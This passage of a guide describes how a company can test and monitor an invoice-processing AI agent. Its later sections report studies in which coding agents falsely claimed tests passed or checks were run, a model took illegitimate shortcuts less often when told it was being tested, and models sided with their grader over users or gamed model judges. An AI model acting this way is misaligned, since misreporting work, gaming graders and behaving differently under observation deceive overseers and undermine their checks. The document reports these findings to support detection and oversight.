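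Shaikh tested the approach in a simulation in which the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. A version of the rule that also accounted for the evidence that continuing might provide handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. A simpler version without this factor handed over 68% of tasks, cost more and got 93.4% right. The first version's lead over the stronger model alone means little, because the simulation made the stronger model equally good at easy and hard tasks.

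The results depended heavily on the small model's estimates. When 30% of its failures gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks even though it needed more help. In a first test with real models, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with seven billion. At the same cost, handing over partway did better than waiting for a finished answer, and the estimates improved as the small model wrote more.

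An agent can ask a stronger model for advice and still do the task itself. In *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026), a small model could ask a stronger one a single question while working on a maths or coding problem. Without training, small models often asked more on easy problems than on hard ones, and the advice often lowered their accuracy. The stronger model saw only the question, and many questions left out details it needed.

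Kim and colleagues first had a seven-billion-parameter model try each problem 16 times alone. They then rewarded it for asking a stronger model about problems it had solved at most 12 times and for not asking about the rest. Next, they trained a second small model to write complete questions and specify how long the stronger model's answer should be. Finally, they trained the first model to use the advice. The method was more accurate at the same cost than existing ways of sharing work between the two models, and it worked with stronger models from other families without further training. In some tests, it matched or beat a router with advance information on which problems the small model would fail, which sent those problems to the stronger model in full.

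## Testing whether an agent keeps to its settings

The invoice agent now has a threshold, an effort level, a token limit and a limit on questions. The harness can enforce some of these settings. For the rest, the company has to test whether changing a setting changes the agent's behaviour, and whether it does so on the right invoices.

### Changing one setting at a time

The company can test each setting in six steps.

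1. Write down what should change when the setting changes, and what should not.
2. Collect past invoices whose correct handling is known, including some pairs that differ in one detail, as in *AgentAbstain*. Give the agent a copy of the records from the day each invoice arrived. If it searches today's records, it will find that the company has already paid nearly all of them.
3. Run the same invoices at several values of the setting, keeping the model, prompt and tools fixed. Mix the order of the runs.
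4. Include values that the model did not meet in training.
5. Run each value more than once.
6. Compare which invoices the agent held back, at equal coverage.

The predictions come first so that nobody can fit them to the results. For the invoice agent, they might look like this.

| Change | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 0.94 to 0.97 | The agent pays fewer invoices | The amounts it proposes and the checks it runs |
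| Effort from high to low | It uses fewer tokens on average | Required checks and approvals |
| Token limit from 20,000 to 10,000 | No invoice uses more than 10,000, and more may stay unpaid | The error rate should not rise |
| Questions from 100 to 50 a day | It asks at most 50 and leaves about 50 more invoices unpaid | The threshold for paying unaided |

Tests should include values the model wasn't trained on, because a model may learn what to do at a few settings without learning the rule. This happened when Dongsun Moon trained a model at two thresholds. A company that rents a model rarely knows which values its developer used, so it should try some unusual ones, such as 0.83.

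Moon derives two checks from the definition of compliance. As the threshold rises, the total number of tasks the agent acts on should not increase, and the agent should not act on any task it abstained from at a lower threshold. Both checks assume that stating a threshold doesn't change the agent's confidence. Neither requires knowing the correct answers, so the company can run them on thousands of ordinary invoices. If the harness applies the threshold instead of the agent, and uses the same saved scores for every threshold value, both checks pass automatically.

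The second check must allow for chance. Suppose the company runs the agent twice at 0.94, and in the second run it pays 15 invoices that it held back in the first. If it also pays about 15 of the held-back invoices at 0.97, random variation could explain them all. If it pays 60, something else is wrong. The check covers only abstentions. A tighter limit on questions can properly lead the agent to pay an invoice at 0.95 that it would otherwise have asked about, because the budget lowers the threshold when no question is available.

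### Holding back the wrong invoices

An agent can pass both checks and still be useless. Suppose the company tests two agents on 1,000 invoices like those of the typical day, with no clerk available. Agent A holds back the invoices most likely to be wrong, while Agent B holds back the ones with the most pages, though page count in this example is unrelated to whether an invoice is correct.

| Threshold | Held back by each agent | Wrong payments, A | Wrong payments, B | Value, A | Value, B |
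|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 24 | 49 | $3,000 | $500 |
| 0.94 | 240 | 10 | 41 | $3,560 | $460 |
| 0.97 | 300 | 7 | 38 | $3,500 | $400 |

Both agents hold back exactly the predicted number of invoices at every threshold. As the threshold rises, Agent B also keeps holding back the same long invoices and adds more. But at a threshold of 0.94, its risk is 5.4%, the same as if it had paid every invoice, and the company earns less than the $600 it would have earned that way.

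The company can test the agent's choices by comparing them with the harness's confidence score at equal coverage. It ranks the 1,000 invoices by score, holds back the lowest 240, and counts the wrong payments among the remaining 760. If there are 10 wrong payments using the score and 41 using the agent's choices, the agent is choosing badly which invoices to hold back.

This comparison can be fragile. Moon found that its results depended on the grader and on how the analysis treated answers that changed from one prompt to the next. The company can repeat the comparison using only the invoices for which the agent proposed the same payment at every threshold. It can avoid the grading problem by checking the harness's log to see whether the agent tried to pay. Moon had to classify written replies. On 240 of them, a model agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, while a fixed rule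 that looked for certain phrases and matching answers agreed 83.8% of the time.

Wrong invoices are rare, so a small random sample would contain too few to tell the two agents apart. Testing 50 known wrong invoices, mixed with correct ones, is more efficient. At 0.94, Agent A would hold back about 41 of the 50 and Agent B about 12.

### How many tasks the test needs

To estimate the agent's risk, the company needs a random sample of tasks in their usual mix. The table shows how many tasks the agent must complete unaided to establish with 95% confidence that its risk is below a given limit.

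| Errors observed | Below 4% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 117 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 156 | 313 | 628 |

The first row comes from the probability that the agent completes every task without an error. If the true risk per task were 4%, that probability would be 0.96⁷⁴, or about 4.9%, for 74 tasks. If the risk were 1%, it would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5.0%, for 299 tasks.

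Tasks on which the agent abstained or asked for help do not count toward the sample. At 76% coverage, the company would need about 393 invoices to get 299 payments. It also has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding invoices until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

The smallest sample is often a poor choice. An agent with a true risk of 1%, well within a 4% limit, would make at least one error in 74 payments more than half the time, and so fail the test. With 156 payments and two errors allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time.

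Five runs on each of 60 invoices give a good estimate of how much the agent varies on those invoices, but the company still has a sample of 60 because the repeated runs add no new invoices.

### Variation between runs

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures how much agents vary. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, one with customer-service tasks and one with open-ended questions that often require browsing the web. Its measure of outcome consistency for a task is

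(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all ten runs scores 1. Nine successes give 0.64, seven give 0.16 and five give 0. (An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results.)

An agent that fails ten times out of ten also scores 1, so consistency means little without accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7% of its tasks and had a consistency score of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that completed 71.1%. Consistency scores across all 15 ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton concludes that accuracy has risen steadily over 24 months of model development while reliability has improved only slightly.

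The invoice company could use the same formula for decisions, with p as the share of runs in which the agent pays the invoice. With few runs, the score is too high on average. An invoice that the agent pays half the time should score 0, but with five runs per invoice, such invoices score 0.2 on average. The company should therefore use the same number of runs for each setting when it compares two settings.

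The tracker also showed large differences in tokens and computing between runs of the same task, so a run at low effort and one at high effort may differ for reasons unrelated to the setting. Yeabin Moon (not the Moon who studied thresholds) gives an example from a competition maths problem, which Claude Sonnet 5 was given five times with high effort requested. Some runs produced wrong answers that cost less than a tenth of a cent each, while another produced a correct answer that cost 39 cents.

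### A setting that should have made no difference

That case comes from a comparison of two requests that should be equivalent. Sonnet 5's default effort is high, and Anthropic's documentation states that setting the default explicitly "produces exactly the same behavior" as leaving the setting out. Yeabin Moon sent the model 30 problems from AIME 2026, five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out.

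| | High effort requested | Setting omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost per call | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
| Cost exceeded by 5% of calls | $0.317 | $0.244 |
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |

Requesting high effort cost about $0.010 more per call (95% interval $0.002 to $0.020). The median costs were almost equal, so a small number of long calls probably account for most of the difference. The data are still consistent with high-effort requests improving accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points.

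The study does not show that the documentation is wrong. All the calls took place in one session on 18 July 2026, and in every pair the high-effort request went out first, so the order or a temporary change in the service could have affected the cost. The company should therefore mix the order of its own runs.

A buyer can't tell from the bill whether an agent kept to its settings. The bill gives the price and the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, but the buyer can't read the reasoning or count its tokens independently. Three thousand reasoning tokens may contain a careful second calculation or the same mistake restated several times. Some services return the effort level along with the answer, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did in Moon's tests, but this only confirms which setting the service applied.

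A very low count of billed tokens is more informative. In preliminary tests, a Sonnet model at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 exam with about ten billed tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. It may have seen the answers before. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, although its visible replies were still short. This suggests that it did a lot of hidden work, but nobody outside the company that runs the model can tell what that work was.

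The length of the visible reply doesn't help either, because Anthropic notes that effort barely changes it on Claude Fable 5.2. To test an effort setting, the invoice company has to rely on average token use and the results, over enough invoices to even out the variation between runs.

### Comparing the report with the tool record

Agents may also report checks they never ran. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with logs from 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only reading files and searching the text of the tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that only lists changes.

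A report that doesn't mention a check is only weak evidence that the agent skipped it, because reports leave out most of the work. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The more an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. An invoice agent told to run three checks might likewise report all three after running two.

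Coding agents often misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. Unfaithful claims included those that the record contradicts and those that go further than the evidence, so the figure covers much more than invented checks.

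They separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Agents misreported the outcome of a check in 21 claims. In 56, they treated a real but limited result as proof of something more. One agent tested a plug-in against an imitation of its host program and reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

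An agent can also check the wrong version of its work. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In one part of the study, records contradicted six reports. Four of them said that code worked or had passed a check, although the code had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

For each claim in a report, the invoice company should look for a matching tool call, read what the tool returned, and confirm that the call concerned the payment the agent made.

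| Claim in the report | What the record should contain | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched past payments" | A search for this supplier and amount | No search, or one for another supplier |
| "There was no duplicate" | A completed search with no match | The search returned an error |
| "I recalculated the total" | A calculation that gives the amount paid | The agent changed the amount afterwards |
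| "The clerk approved it" | Approval of this amount and account | The approval was for an earlier amount |

A second model can do much of this comparison if it has the right material. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, gives its coding judge the agent's report along with the task, the tool record, the changes to the files, the test results and the final state. It instructs the judge not to guess at the agent's hidden reasoning or intent. The same rule seems right for the invoice company, since a false report can mislead a clerk whether or not the agent meant it to.

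Results with model judges vary widely. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when they simply prompted it to look for unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had worse results with a smaller, older Claude model. It rated 67% of 99 sampled claims as supported by the logs, but a person who read the same logs accepted only 36%. The company should therefore have someone check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including claims the judge accepted.

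The record may also be incomplete. In *Hearsay* (2026), 33 of 395 records written by agent harnesses would have misled a reader, mostly because tool calls were missing. For a sample of invoices, the company can compare the harness's log with the database's list of searches and the bank's list of payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a claim of completion should point to a state somebody can inspect. For a paid invoice, that is the bank's confirmation.

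### Whether training reduces false reports

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's system card for those models, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

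These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways, so they don't show which part of the training caused the results. A direct experiment would be to train two copies of one model, penalise only one for claims that the tool record contradicts, and compare their reports on new tasks.

Training can also make the problem worse if the reward depends on how successful the work sounds. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from model judges without making the predictions more accurate.

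### From the test to real work

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test may not predict what the agent does in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that offered an obvious illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

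*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators in Anthropic's own audits linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

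One reason to expect a gap is that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for satisfying whatever grades its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. The experiment used an older model and beliefs supplied by the researchers, so it doesn't establish that current products behave this way. But an agent with this tendency could keep to its threshold more closely when it expects to be graded than when it only has an operator's instruction.

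Reading the agent's reasoning may not show whether it keeps to its settings, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

The company can at least remove obvious signs of a test. Princeton found that the file paths given to its agents contained the benchmark's name, that a folder they could open held the correct answers, and that some agents went straight to online copies of the answers. For invoices, the most realistic test uses the day's real work, so the agent sees the same documents, tools and messages as it would in use. The agent handles new invoices as usual, and the harness holds its payments until a clerk has reviewed them.

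In half of the test runs, the company can also tell the agent that it is being tested. If that changes how many invoices it pays or which checks it runs, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour at work. If nothing changes, the company learns less, because the agent may have recognised the other runs as tests without being told.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the agent is at work, the company can compare its behaviour with the test results.

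| What to watch | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and number of questions | Daily | New kinds of invoice, or a threshold the agent no longer follows |
| Errors in audited payments | Daily sample, monthly total | Confidence no longer matches results |
| Median and highest token use | Daily | The effort level now works differently |
| Limits reached and jobs left half done | Daily | The budget no longer suits the work |
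| Reports that the tool record contradicts | Weekly sample | The agent is skipping or misreporting checks |
| Decisions on a fixed set of old invoices | Weekly, and after any change | The model, prompt or tools have changed |

Coverage gives the earliest warning because the company can measure it without checking whether the payments were right. If the agent normally pays 76% of 1,000 similar invoices a day, coverage would fall below 72% by chance on only about one day in a thousand. In practice coverage varies more than that, since a supplier may send a month of bills at once, so the company should base its alarm on past variation. A fall in coverage may be the correct response to harder invoices. A rise deserves at least as much attention, because the agent may be paying invoices it used to hold back.

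Rerunning a fixed set of invoices shows whether the agent has changed, because the invoices stay the same. Suppose the company reruns 200 old invoices each week, with the old records, and the agent normally decides about four differently from the week before. Twelve or more changes would happen by chance less than once in a thousand weeks. At no more than ten cents an invoice, each run costs at most $20. The company should also reword the instructions in some runs, since Princeton researchers found that models handle technical faults well but that rewording affects some models much more than others.

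Princeton's *Key Findings* also recommends incident reports and regular retesting to catch unannounced declines. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in its safety tests, so actions involving money need the closest monitoring. When OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra and similar models internally, it monitors everything the agent does, including its reasoning. The invoice company can't read the hidden reasoning of a rented model, but it can keep a record of every tool call and every version of the prompt.

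When a measure crosses its alarm level, the company should return to the last combination of model, prompt and settings that passed the full test, if the provider still offers that model. If the provider no longer offers it, the agent can keep preparing payments for the clerk to review until the new combination has passed.
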